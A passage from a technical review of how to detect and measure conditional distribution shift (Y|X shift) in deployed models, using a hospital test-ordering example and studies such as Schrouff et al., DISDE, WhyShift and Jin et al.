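In the two-variable hospital, about 30 tested patients from the new period with known diagnoses would be enough to tell the two explanations apart four times out of five.

The comparison needs more care when there are more inputs. An ordinary two-sample test checks whether two sets of records come from the same joint distribution. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that such a test may report a difference because the inputs differ, even if the outcome depends on them in the same way. For example, it could report a difference for a hospital with older patients even if the hospital's medicine has not changed. The evaluator therefore has to compare P(Y|X) between the settings while allowing P(X) to vary.

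When the inputs are continuous, data cannot show whether P(Y|X) has changed without further assumptions. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that if a test keeps its false alarm rate below a chosen level for every possible distribution, its chance of detecting a real difference is no higher than that level. The proof builds on a result by Shah and Peters in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). Suppose that 60% of patients with a blood pressure of about 140 are sick at one hospital and 40% at another. P(Y|X) could still be the same at both hospitals if disease depends on the sixth decimal place of the reading and their patients differ in that decimal. This is implausible, but a test that must allow for it can never conclude that P(Y|X) differs. Practical tests therefore assume that risk changes smoothly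 with the inputs. Inputs with only a few categories, such as tested and untested, do not have this problem.

### Testing one mechanism at a time

Knowing that P(Y|X) has changed does not tell us whether doctors, patients or equipment changed it. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, propose a procedure that examines one variable at a time. It requires a small dataset from the new setting and a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

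Let S be the setting, with S = 0 for the old one and S = 1 for the new one, and let U be the variable of interest. The setting can affect U directly, or indirectly through other variables. The evaluator chooses variables V that block every indirect path, normally the direct causes of U in the diagram, and tests whether

P(U|V, S=0) = P(U|V, S=1).

The evaluator weights the cases so that V has the same distribution in both settings, then compares the weighted averages of U. The weights come from a classifier that predicts a case's setting from V. If U is complicated, such as an image, the evaluator replaces it with a summary, for example the output of a model that predicts the outcome from U.

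In the running example, U is the test order and V is disease. The epidemic raises the share of sick patients to 80% and the testing rate from 50% to 64%. The evaluator gives each sick patient a weight of 0.625 and each healthy one a weight of 2.5, so that both groups count equally, as they did before. The weighted testing rate returns to 50%, which correctly suggests that doctors have not changed their habits. If doctors instead start testing 90% of sick and healthy patients alike, the weighted rate is 90% and the statistical test detects a new policy.

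Comparing averages can miss a shift. If the hospital switches to testing every second patient, testing falls among the sick and rises among the healthy by the same amount. The weighted rate is 50% before and after, so the procedure detects no change. Schrouff and colleagues note that a difference in averages proves a difference in distributions, but the reverse is not true. In this hospital, the evaluator could detect the change by comparing testing rates for the sick and the healthy separately.

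Schrouff and colleagues checked the procedure on data from dermatology patients. When they compared the data with itself, between 2% and 8.5% of the tests for each diagnosis were false alarms, against an intended 5%. After they removed some younger acne patients, the procedure correctly found changes in age and in diagnoses given age, but none in the photographs given both. In a third check, they shuffled the diagnoses at random, and the procedure detected new diagnosis rates for 19 of 27 conditions but again found no change in the photographs. Shuffling breaks the link between a photograph and its diagnosis, so the distribution of photographs given the diagnosis did change, and the test missed it. The researchers nevertheless count this result as a success because they had not altered any images.

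### Skin photographs and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues studied why a model that works equally well for different groups of patients in one place may not in another. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs sent to an online service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia. The right condition was among the model's top three guesses in 88.5% of the US cases and 79.4% of the Colombian cases. The largest gap between age groups grew from 1 percentage point to 13.

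The Colombian and US data differed at every step of the procedure. The Colombian patients were slightly older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories were more common in one country than the other, and the photographs differed even for patients with the same diagnosis. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States, although only 18 Colombian cases were in this group.

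A comparison with 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand found differences in 25 categories. The number is higher partly because the larger sample makes small differences easier to detect. Doctors at these clinics had also confirmed some diagnoses by biopsy, whereas the American diagnoses came from clinicians' opinions. The test cannot distinguish a real difference in disease from a difference in how doctors diagnose it.

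The second application used intensive care records from one Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would stay for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on 17,641 patients from general units and applied it to 10,442 from heart units. Its overall accuracy changed little, from 78.6% to 79.7%, but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. Patients in the two kinds of unit differed in age and sex. They also differed in earlier illnesses after accounting for age and sex, and in treatments after accounting for all of these. The tests found no significant difference in laboratory results and vital signs, or in length of stay, after accounting for the other variables.

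Where the test detected no difference, the result is only weak evidence of stability. A classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87.2% accuracy from patients' demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments, which means that few patients in one kind had close counterparts in the other. As Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the weights vary widely and reduces the test's power. They also reduced all the laboratory results and vital signs to a single prediction, which could hide changes in individual measurements.

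The diagnosis was still useful. Because several parts of the distribution had changed, the researchers expected that a correction made in the general units would not work in the heart units. When they adjusted the predictions to treat age groups equally, the accuracy gap shrank from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but grew to 11.4 in the heart units.

### Patterns across many settings

With data from more than two settings, the evaluator can also look at which variables change together. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses this to distinguish two hidden problems, selection of the cases and an unrecorded common cause. Suppose a dataset includes only tested patients, and that age affects disease and disease affects testing. If doctors begin to reserve the test for more obvious cases, the rate of disease at a given age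 and the distribution of age both change in the data. If instead everyone is in the data and an unrecorded cause of disease becomes more common, the rate of disease at a given age changes but the distribution of age does not.

More generally, a change in selection affects the variables that determine selection and everything that causes them, while a change in an unrecorded cause affects only the variables it acts on directly. The theorem assumes a single hidden variable, and the method requires each mechanism to stay the same between most pairs of settings and to change independently of the others. The requirement on mechanisms is reasonable for laboratory experiments that alter one thing at a time, and Nanavati and colleagues report good results on cell-signalling data. It is less plausible for hospitals, given how many differences Schrouff and colleagues found between units in the same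 building.

### What a single dataset cannot separate

Shahin and colleagues prove that one dataset is not enough to determine how much of what a model has learned comes from test results and how much from doctors' decisions to order them, if those decisions may depend on what the test would have shown. In that case, an evaluator with records from only one hospital cannot use this division to anticipate the effects of a new testing policy.

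Let L be the level that a test would show, whether or not anybody orders it. The outcome Y is on record for everyone, but L only for tested patients. The theorem uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The total information about the outcome splits into two parts:

I(Y; L,O) = I(Y; O) + I(Y; L|O).

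The data determine I(Y; O), the contribution of the order. The contribution of the level can lie anywhere from

P(O=1) I(Y; L|O=1) to P(O=1) I(Y; L|O=1) + P(O=0) H(Y|O=0),

where H(Y|O=0) is the uncertainty about the outcome among untested patients.

The theorem assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the test and some chance of not getting it, and that an order has no effect on the outcome beyond what the patient's physiology explains. It also assumes that every combination of outcome and level occurs among tested patients and that L can take at least as many values as Y. Doctors usually order tests to guide treatment, so orders may well affect outcomes, but allowing for this would only add possibilities.

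The proof constructs different hospitals that would produce the same records. The records contain every patient's outcome but only the tested patients' levels. We can fill in the missing levels with almost any pattern and then choose test-ordering habits that would have led to exactly these records. The lower limit comes from filling in levels unrelated to the outcome, which add no information. The upper limit comes from filling in levels that predict the outcome almost perfectly, which removes nearly all the uncertainty about untested patients.

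In the running example, suppose the test is abnormal for two thirds of tested sick patients and one third of tested healthy ones. The order provides 0.16 bits of information about disease. The order and the level together could provide between 0.19 and 0.61 bits, depending on what the untested patients' results would have been. Under the earlier assumption that results depend only on disease, they provide 0.22 bits, but nothing in the records supports this value over others in the range.

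Replacing the blanks with a code does not help. If a database stores an unmeasured lactate level as −1, the lactate column also records who had the test. Partial information decomposition, a technique for dividing information between two sources, then counts all the information the order provides as shared with the lactate value. Shahin and colleagues prove that every standard version of the technique does this, even if measured lactate levels predict nothing. Analysing only tested patients avoids the code, but they all have an order, so the analysis cannot measure what ordering contributes.

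Despite the theorem, a model that includes the test order among its inputs can predict well under the current policy. But when the hospital extends testing, the new results will come from the kind of patient whose results are missing from the old records, so the hospital cannot tell from those records how much the new results will improve the model's predictions.

### Measuring every patient

If staff perform a test on everyone, no results are missing and the theorem no longer applies. Some hospitals nearly do this with basic blood tests on admission. The division is also possible if the untested patients' levels can be inferred, for instance because doctors decide whom to test using only recorded facts. Shahin and colleagues suggest looking for changes in test ordering that do not depend on the patients, such as a new guideline that different wards adopt at different times.

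Even when every patient is tested, hospitals may differ both in their patients and in how a disease affects them, and the earlier result about comparing hospitals shows how hard these differences are to separate. Two imperfect tests can separate them in a simple case. Suppose that patients either have a condition or do not, that two hospitals perform both tests on everyone, and that the condition is more common at one hospital. Suppose also that each test has the same error rates at both hospitals, and that its errors are unrelated to the other test's errors and to the outcome. The six unknowns are the condition's prevalence at each hospital and two error rates for each test. Each hospital's records provide three independent proportions of test results, and the resulting six are enough to solve for the unknowns. The evaluator can then calculate how the condition affects outcomes at each hospital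 and check whether the effect is the same. Laboratory staff may be able to judge the assumptions about test errors.

### Changes in the patients and changes in the records

Companies that run models in live software have a similar problem, but they can often inspect the process that creates their data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from changes in how a system records it. Their main example is a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match users with their listening history and enters zeros, in which case the users are no more likely to leave than before.

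Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of departures it catches. Input reweighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which assumes that only the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

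| What changed | Assume no change in score | Input reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds. When it does not, the correction is worse than making none.

They propose reproducing both changes on old data with known outcomes. The evaluator first uses the system's logs to find out what has gone wrong, such as how often matching fails or how out of date a table is, and introduces the same faults into the old records. The evaluator then reweights those records to match the new population, using only variables that the faults have not affected. Finally, the model makes predictions from the altered records, and the evaluator scores them against the known outcomes. Repeating the test with one fault removed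 estimates how much repairing that fault would help.

The experiments used twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and three others, on subscriptions, journey times and loan defaults. The differences between populations were real, but the researchers added the faults. When values went missing in the TableShift data, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.048 with no correction, 0.040 with input reweighting and 0.026 with the combined method. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults with missing values its error was 0.034, compared with 0.029 from assuming no change in F1. Accounting for the population also improved estimates of the benefit of repairs in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly.

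A twelve-week simulation of the subscription model shows how engineers might use such estimates. In week 6, matching failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and the estimates correctly pointed to a fault in the payment data instead. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the rate of departures nearly doubled. The researchers could not establish the cause, but performance fell even without the added faults. Reweighting reproduces only population changes that show up in the unaffected variables, and it assumes that the relationship between those variables and everything else has not changed.

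The method also depends on good logs. In most of the experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present. When four faults occurred together and the researchers specified only some of them, the estimates became less accurate but were still useful on average. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault.

A new testing policy, like a recording fault, changes the records but not the patients. If the hospital's written rules show that staff now test a random 90% of patients, an evaluator can replace the orders in the old records with random ones at that rate and find that the crude rule's true accuracy is 50%. The rate alone is not enough, because doctors might instead keep their old orders and add random ones until 90% of patients have a test. The sick would then still be slightly more likely to get a test, and the accuracy would be 54.6%.

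For a model that uses test results, the evaluator would also need results for the newly tested patients. If nobody ordered a blood test, there is no result to recover, unlike a listening history missing after a failed match, which engineers can often recover from another table. The evaluator must therefore fill in the missing results using an assumption about untested patients that cannot be checked against the old records.

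## How much of the performance lost in practice comes from conditional shift?

Once a hospital has diagnoses from before and after a change, it can calculate how much of a model's lost accuracy came from a different mix of patients and how much from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes (Y|X shift). Researchers have done this on several large datasets, mostly outside medicine. This method measures total Y|X shift, so it would combine the effect of a new testing policy with the effects of a better treatment or a new way of diagnosing the disease.

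### Comparing losses on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition". Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on old cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its average loss on new cases with the same inputs. The difference R_Q(x) − R_P(x) is the effect of the Y|X shift on cases of that kind. To get a single figure, DISDE averages this difference over a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both settings. If p and q are the old and new densities of the inputs, the shared density is

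s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The total change in loss, E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ], is then the sum of three terms:

| Term | Formula | When it is large | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shift, old to shared inputs | E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] | Hard cases that already occurred have become more common | Reweight the old data and retrain |
| Y\|X shift | E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] | Cases with the same inputs now have a higher loss | Collect new outcomes or add a missing variable |
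| X shift, shared to new inputs | E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)] | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent before | Collect outcomes for those cases |

Cai and colleagues illustrate DISDE with a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. In slides for the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong attributes a Y|X shift between the two states to the model's omission of education, which affects whether people find work. The slides also show DISDE applied to shifts that the researchers created. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, DISDE correctly attributed the performance loss to new kinds of input, such as older people.

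To estimate the terms, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs. With equal numbers of each, an old case's weight is the classifier's probability that it is new, and a new case's weight is the probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier places confidently therefore get little weight. These weights lie between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can grow without limit. But if the two settings have little in common, a few cases will carry most of the weight. The evaluator also needs outcomes from both settings, so they can use DISDE to explain a loss only after it has happened.

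### How the choice of inputs changes the answer

In the running example, the hospital starts testing 90% of all patients, and the crude rule's error rate rises from 26.9% to 50% among both tested and untested patients. The rise is the same for every input, so DISDE attributes all 23.1 percentage points to Y|X shift.

The hospital that tests by age is more instructive. Its move to testing 90% of both age groups lowers the crude rule's accuracy from 66% to 50%. The split of those 16 points depends on whether the evaluator counts age as an input:

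| Term | Test order only | Age and test order |
|---|---|---|
| X shift, old to shared inputs | 0 | 4.2 |
| Y\|X shift | 16 | 0 |
| X shift, shared to new inputs | 0 | 11.8 |

Both columns correctly describe the same event. A large Y|X term can therefore mean that the developer left out a variable whose distribution has changed, and adding that variable may let reweighting correct the shift.

The terms can also cancel. In the epidemic that raises the share of sick patients to 80%, the crude rule's accuracy doesn't change, but DISDE gives a loss of 3.4 points from Y|X shift and a gain of 3.4 points from X shift. When one term is negative, the percentage of a loss "due to Y|X shift" is hard to interpret.

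Cai and colleagues allow the evaluator to replace X in the formulas with other variables, including the outcome. With disease in place of X, the method separates a change in how many patients are sick from a change in what the records of sick and healthy patients look like. Both parts are zero for the epidemic. For the move to 90% testing, all 23.1 points come from the change in the records, which only the testing policy can cause in the two-variable hospital. An evaluator studying a particular conditional shift should therefore choose variables that match it, as with the choice of Z in a worst-case search.

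### When the inputs do not overlap

In an earlier example, doctors lower the age for testing from 65 to 50. The old records contain no tested 55-year-olds, so R_P is undefined for them and nobody can tell whether their risk has changed. DISDE gives these patients no weight in the shared distribution and counts any loss on them in the X-shift term for new inputs, even if the disease has also become more common at that age. When the two settings have few inputs in common, a small Y|X term is therefore weak evidence that P(Y|X) is stable.

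Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that conditional probabilities under P are unique only for inputs that can occur under P. If new inputs fall outside that set, the average of P(Y|X) over them can take any value, so a measure of Y|X shift that uses this average is not well defined.

Their solution is to compare cases that are close to each other instead of identical. Entropic optimal transport pairs old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between partners is small, and a penalty term ensures that there is only one best pairing. The new measure of Y|X shift is

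E[ W₁(P(Y|x_P), Q(Y|x_Q)) ],

where the average runs over the pairs (x_P, x_Q). W₁ is the distance between two outcome distributions, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is just the difference between the two risks. Chen and Xia prove that this measure has a single value even when the old and new inputs do not overlap. They also prove an upper limit on the new error, which adds multiples of the X shift and the Y|X shift to the old error.

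But the measure can indicate a Y|X shift where there is none. Suppose the risk of a disease rises by one percentage point with each year of age, and the new patients are all ten years older. The method then pairs patients who are ten years apart on average and gives a Y|X shift of about 0.10, although the risk at any given age is the same as before. The estimator adds a further error because it compares recorded outcomes, not risks. In the two-variable hospital, two tested patients differ in disease status 39% of the time, so the estimate would be about 0.39 even with no shift. Chen and Xia prove that this excess disappears when the inputs determine the outcome, and is otherwise bounded by the noise in the outcomes.

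Chen and Xia applied the method to a public contest in which thousands of people tried to predict the transition temperatures of mutated enzymes. The data covered 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on 60 families and calculated the upper limit on its error for each of the other 120. The limits followed the actual errors closely, and they concluded that contestants' models failed to generalise because of a large Y|X shift between families. This is plausible, but part of the measured shift could come from differences between the inputs of paired enzymes or from noise in the temperatures.

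### WhyShift and its two percentages

The most quoted figures on how common Y|X shift is come from WhyShift, a collection of five datasets presented in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Three use US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two are for predicting the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride will take more than half an hour. Liu and colleagues trained models in one place or year, tested them in others, and used DISDE to split the performance losses.

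The paper gives different figures in two places. The introduction refers to 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and attributes 80% of these losses primarily to Y|X shift. According to a later passage, which also refers to 169 pairs with such losses, Y|X shift accounts for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of the loss in 70.2%. Namkoong, a co-author, repeats the 80% figure in the slides.

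The figure of 169 is probably the number of all possible pairs, not the number with large losses. Models from one state can be tested on 50 other census areas in each of three tasks, 13 other states for accidents, three other cities for taxis and three other years for health insurance, which adds up to 169. One of these pairs, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost only 6.4 points. The percentages from the later passage do not fit a total of 169, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47 pairs, with 41 above one half and 33 above 60%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the results support nothing more precise than "roughly four fifths or more".

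The pairs are also less varied than their number suggests. Of the 169 possible pairs, 150 come from three census questions, each with a single state as the source. If California's labour market is unusual, that will affect its comparisons with many other states, and each comparison is counted separately. The results also come from the best version of only one kind of model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Another model could lose accuracy on different cases.

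Liu and colleagues have since revised and extended the paper under a new title. Y|X shifts are still the most common kind in both the 2024 revision of *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and the August 2025 version, which has eight datasets and 172 pairs. These results support the general finding but do not settle which of the two 2023 percentages is right.

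Standard tests of robustness may miss these shifts. Liu and colleagues took five popular tabular benchmarks, trained a model on the largest group by race and sex, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They then calculated the relative regret,

E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1,

where f_P is the best model for the old setting. If that model is wrong about 20% of the new cases and the best possible model about 10%, the relative regret is 100%. It was small in all five benchmarks, so the link between inputs and outcomes was much the same in both groups. A model that passes such a test could still do badly in another state.

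### Choosing a model by its benchmark rank

People often choose the model that scores best on a benchmark and assume it will also score best on their own data. Studies of image classifiers have supported this assumption, finding that accuracy on new data rises almost linearly with accuracy on the old data. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven settings, using 22 training methods with 200 configurations each. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that is explained by a linear fit on accuracy on the old data.

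| Setting | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
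| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well only in the two settings where X shift dominates, and Liu and colleagues created one of those artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. Among the other five, a larger share of Y|X shift does not go with a worse fit. The fit is best for taxis (100% Y|X shift) and worst for accidents (60%). The seven settings show that the straight-line pattern does not always hold, but they were hand-picked and are too few to establish how R² depends on the type of shift.

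When R² is low, a developer can't use a small lead on the benchmark to predict with much confidence which model will do better elsewhere. Among models a developer would consider using, R² could be even lower than the table shows, because the 4,400 configurations in each setting include poor ones that may do badly everywhere, which would raise R². The order of the methods changed from setting to setting, especially for income in Puerto Rico and for moving house in Hawaii. Benchmark results still had some value, since ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven settings. They lost about as much accuracy as other methods when applied elsewhere, but they started from a higher level.

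Training for the worst case did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues tried several methods that search a robustness set for the worst-case distribution during training, and the results depended heavily on the configuration. In the 2024 revision, they report that the type of model and the way they chose its settings mattered more than the shape or size of the robustness set. One possible reason, according to Namkoong's slides, is that the worst-case distributions from California's data did not match any real state. A model trained for them was inaccurate even in California. When the researchers trained tree models on another worst-case distribution, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved but overall accuracy fell sharply. Thams and colleagues raised a similar objection to implausible worst cases in evaluation.

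A little data from the new location was more useful. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, choosing each method's configuration by its accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both the tree models and the worst-case methods, while choosing it by performance on the worst-off group in California did not.

### Puerto Rico and the missing variable

Liu and colleagues also looked for the people whose outcomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They trained an income model on each place, weighting both sets of data towards the shared distribution, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed for each person. They then used a small decision tree to identify the group with the largest differences. For XGBoost, this group was college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

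The group was useful for deciding where to collect data. Liu and colleagues found that adding 250 people from it to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 randomly chosen Puerto Ricans.

Many jobs in the group depend on communication, which suggested that language might be the missing variable. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, but the original dataset did not include language. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census records, the model's loss of accuracy between the two places fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, and most of the Y|X shift disappeared.

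The result resembles the example of the hospital that tests by age, where recording age turns a Y|X shift into an X shift. But it does not prove that language skills cause the difference in income. Many Puerto Ricans but few Californians speak little English, so the new variable also helps indicate who lives in Puerto Rico, where incomes are generally lower. This would improve the model even if English had no effect on pay. When Liu and colleagues applied the same model to South Dakota, adding English proficiency made no significant difference, so a variable that explains the loss in one place may not help in another.

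Researchers can also search over variables instead of people. For the health insurance model that moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, Namkoong reports that the outcome's relationship with income had shifted the most. When the researchers trained for the worst case over a few variables, the results varied greatly depending on which variables they chose.

With SHIFT, a method from 2025, an evaluator first tests whether any subgroup has lost an unacceptable amount of performance through a change in its inputs or in its outcomes. If so, the evaluator checks whether changes in a few variables can explain that subgroup's loss. This could help a hospital because a new testing policy may affect only some patients. If doctors start ordering a test for every older patient but don't change how they treat younger ones, the average loss could be small while the model becomes unreliable for older patients.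 The search for the worst-off patients by Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues found such groups from a single dataset, but it could not show whether a change in testing or in disease would cause the problem.

### Are images and text different?

Y|X shift may be rarer when people label the inputs by looking at them, as Duchi and colleagues expect. Liu and colleagues argue that images and text usually contain most of what determines the label, unless the labels are very noisy, whereas tables leave out many causes of the outcome. All their datasets are tables, so they do not measure this difference.

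The argument depends on how the labels arise, not on whether the input is an image, text or a table. For example, a model might predict from clinical notes whether a patient will return to hospital, but the outcome depends on treatment and home life that the notes may not mention. The correct answer to the same question can also change over time, as when a country elects a new leader. We expect Y|X shifts in both cases.

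Performance can also drop without conditional shift. In Hu and Su's experiment, invented conversations misled language models even though the correct answers had not changed. The attack is therefore a covariate shift if the conversation counts as part of the input.

In the few measurements on images, researchers often compare features that a model has extracted, because an image has too many pixels for an easy comparison of shared inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for satellite images to find out why a training method designed to cope with distribution shift did no better than ordinary training across regions and years. If the features leave out something that matters for the label, a Y|X shift can appear in the features even though the relationship between pixels and labels has not changed.

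Chen and Xia used features in the same way for two image benchmarks. On handwritten digits with altered colours, training methods that make features more alike across settings had both lower upper bounds on the error and lower actual errors. On pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, the bounds were much looser but still rose and fell with the errors.

Results on language data are harder to compare with those of WhyShift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets from vision, language and healthcare, and classified several ways a shift can harm groups that are rare in the training data. Their work concerns differences between subgroups, so it provides no figure for language models comparable to the 80% figure.

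### Replications at 65 sites

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from WhyShift. It analysed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. Together they include 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, on subjects such as moral judgement and how people respond to gains and losses. The laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could, but their participants differed in age, gender, politics, education and income.

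For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues tried to predict the result at one site using only its participants' characteristics and the full data from the other. They calculated ranges that should contain the result 95% of the time if those characteristics accounted for every difference between the sites. The ranges contained it less often than that, and sometimes less often than ranges calculated without adjusting for the characteristics. The adjustment also did not consistently bring the predictions closer to the actual results. As in WhyShift, differences in the inputs were not enough to explain what changed between places.

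But Jin and colleagues also found that the Y|X shift was usually no stronger than the covariate shift, once they had put both on a comparable scale. Let φ be a quantity whose average is the result of the experiment, such as the effect of a treatment, and let φ_P(X) be its expected value at the old site for a person with characteristics X. The two measures are

Y|X shift: |E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))

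covariate shift: √( (1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_l] − E_P[X_l])² / Var_P(X_l) ),

where sd_P is the standard deviation at the old site and the sum runs over the L characteristics. Each measure gives a movement in units of how much people at the old site already vary. The Y|X measure requires results from the new site, while the covariate measure requires only the participants' characteristics.

The difference in scale explains most of the apparent conflict with WhyShift, which measures contributions to a loss, whereas Jin and colleagues compare the strength of the shifts. Suppose that participants' characteristics explain 4% of the variation in a result, and that the explained and unexplained parts each move by a tenth of their own standard deviation in the same direction. The explained part then adds 0.02 standard deviations of the result to the difference between the sites, and the unexplained part adds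 0.098. About 83% of the difference therefore comes from Y|X shift, even though the two shifts are equally strong.

They propose a random-shift model to explain why the covariate shift tends to be larger than the Y|X shift. The model divides the population into many small groups of equal size, defined by recorded and unrecorded characteristics, and makes each group more or less common by an independent random amount. These changes have no preferred direction, so they affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree. But some of the variation in the results comes from randomly assigning participants to treatments, which the experimenters do the same way everywhere. That part does not shift, so the standardised Y|X shift tends to be smaller.

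Jin and colleagues used this to build a practical method that adjusts the old result for the participants' characteristics, then widens the range around it, assuming the Y|X shift is at most as strong as the measured covariate shift. For most hypotheses, these ranges contained the new result about 95% of the time. Ranges that allowed for the worst possible Y|X shift did too, but they were much wider.

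The laboratories in these projects were trying to avoid differences, and the organisers of one project chose sites where they expected the original findings to hold, so the shifts were mostly accidental. Jin and colleagues warn that their model may not apply when researchers change how they recruit participants, for instance from university students to middle-aged people. A new testing policy is a deliberate change of this kind. It acts on many patients in the same direction, and it need not change the recorded inputs as much as it changes the link between inputs and outcomes.

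The running example shows how the limit can fail. Measured on the crude rule's loss, the Y|X shift has a strength of 0.52 both when the hospital tests 90% of everyone and when it tests every second patient. The covariate shift is 0.8 in the first case, so the limit holds, but it is zero in the second, so the limit fails.
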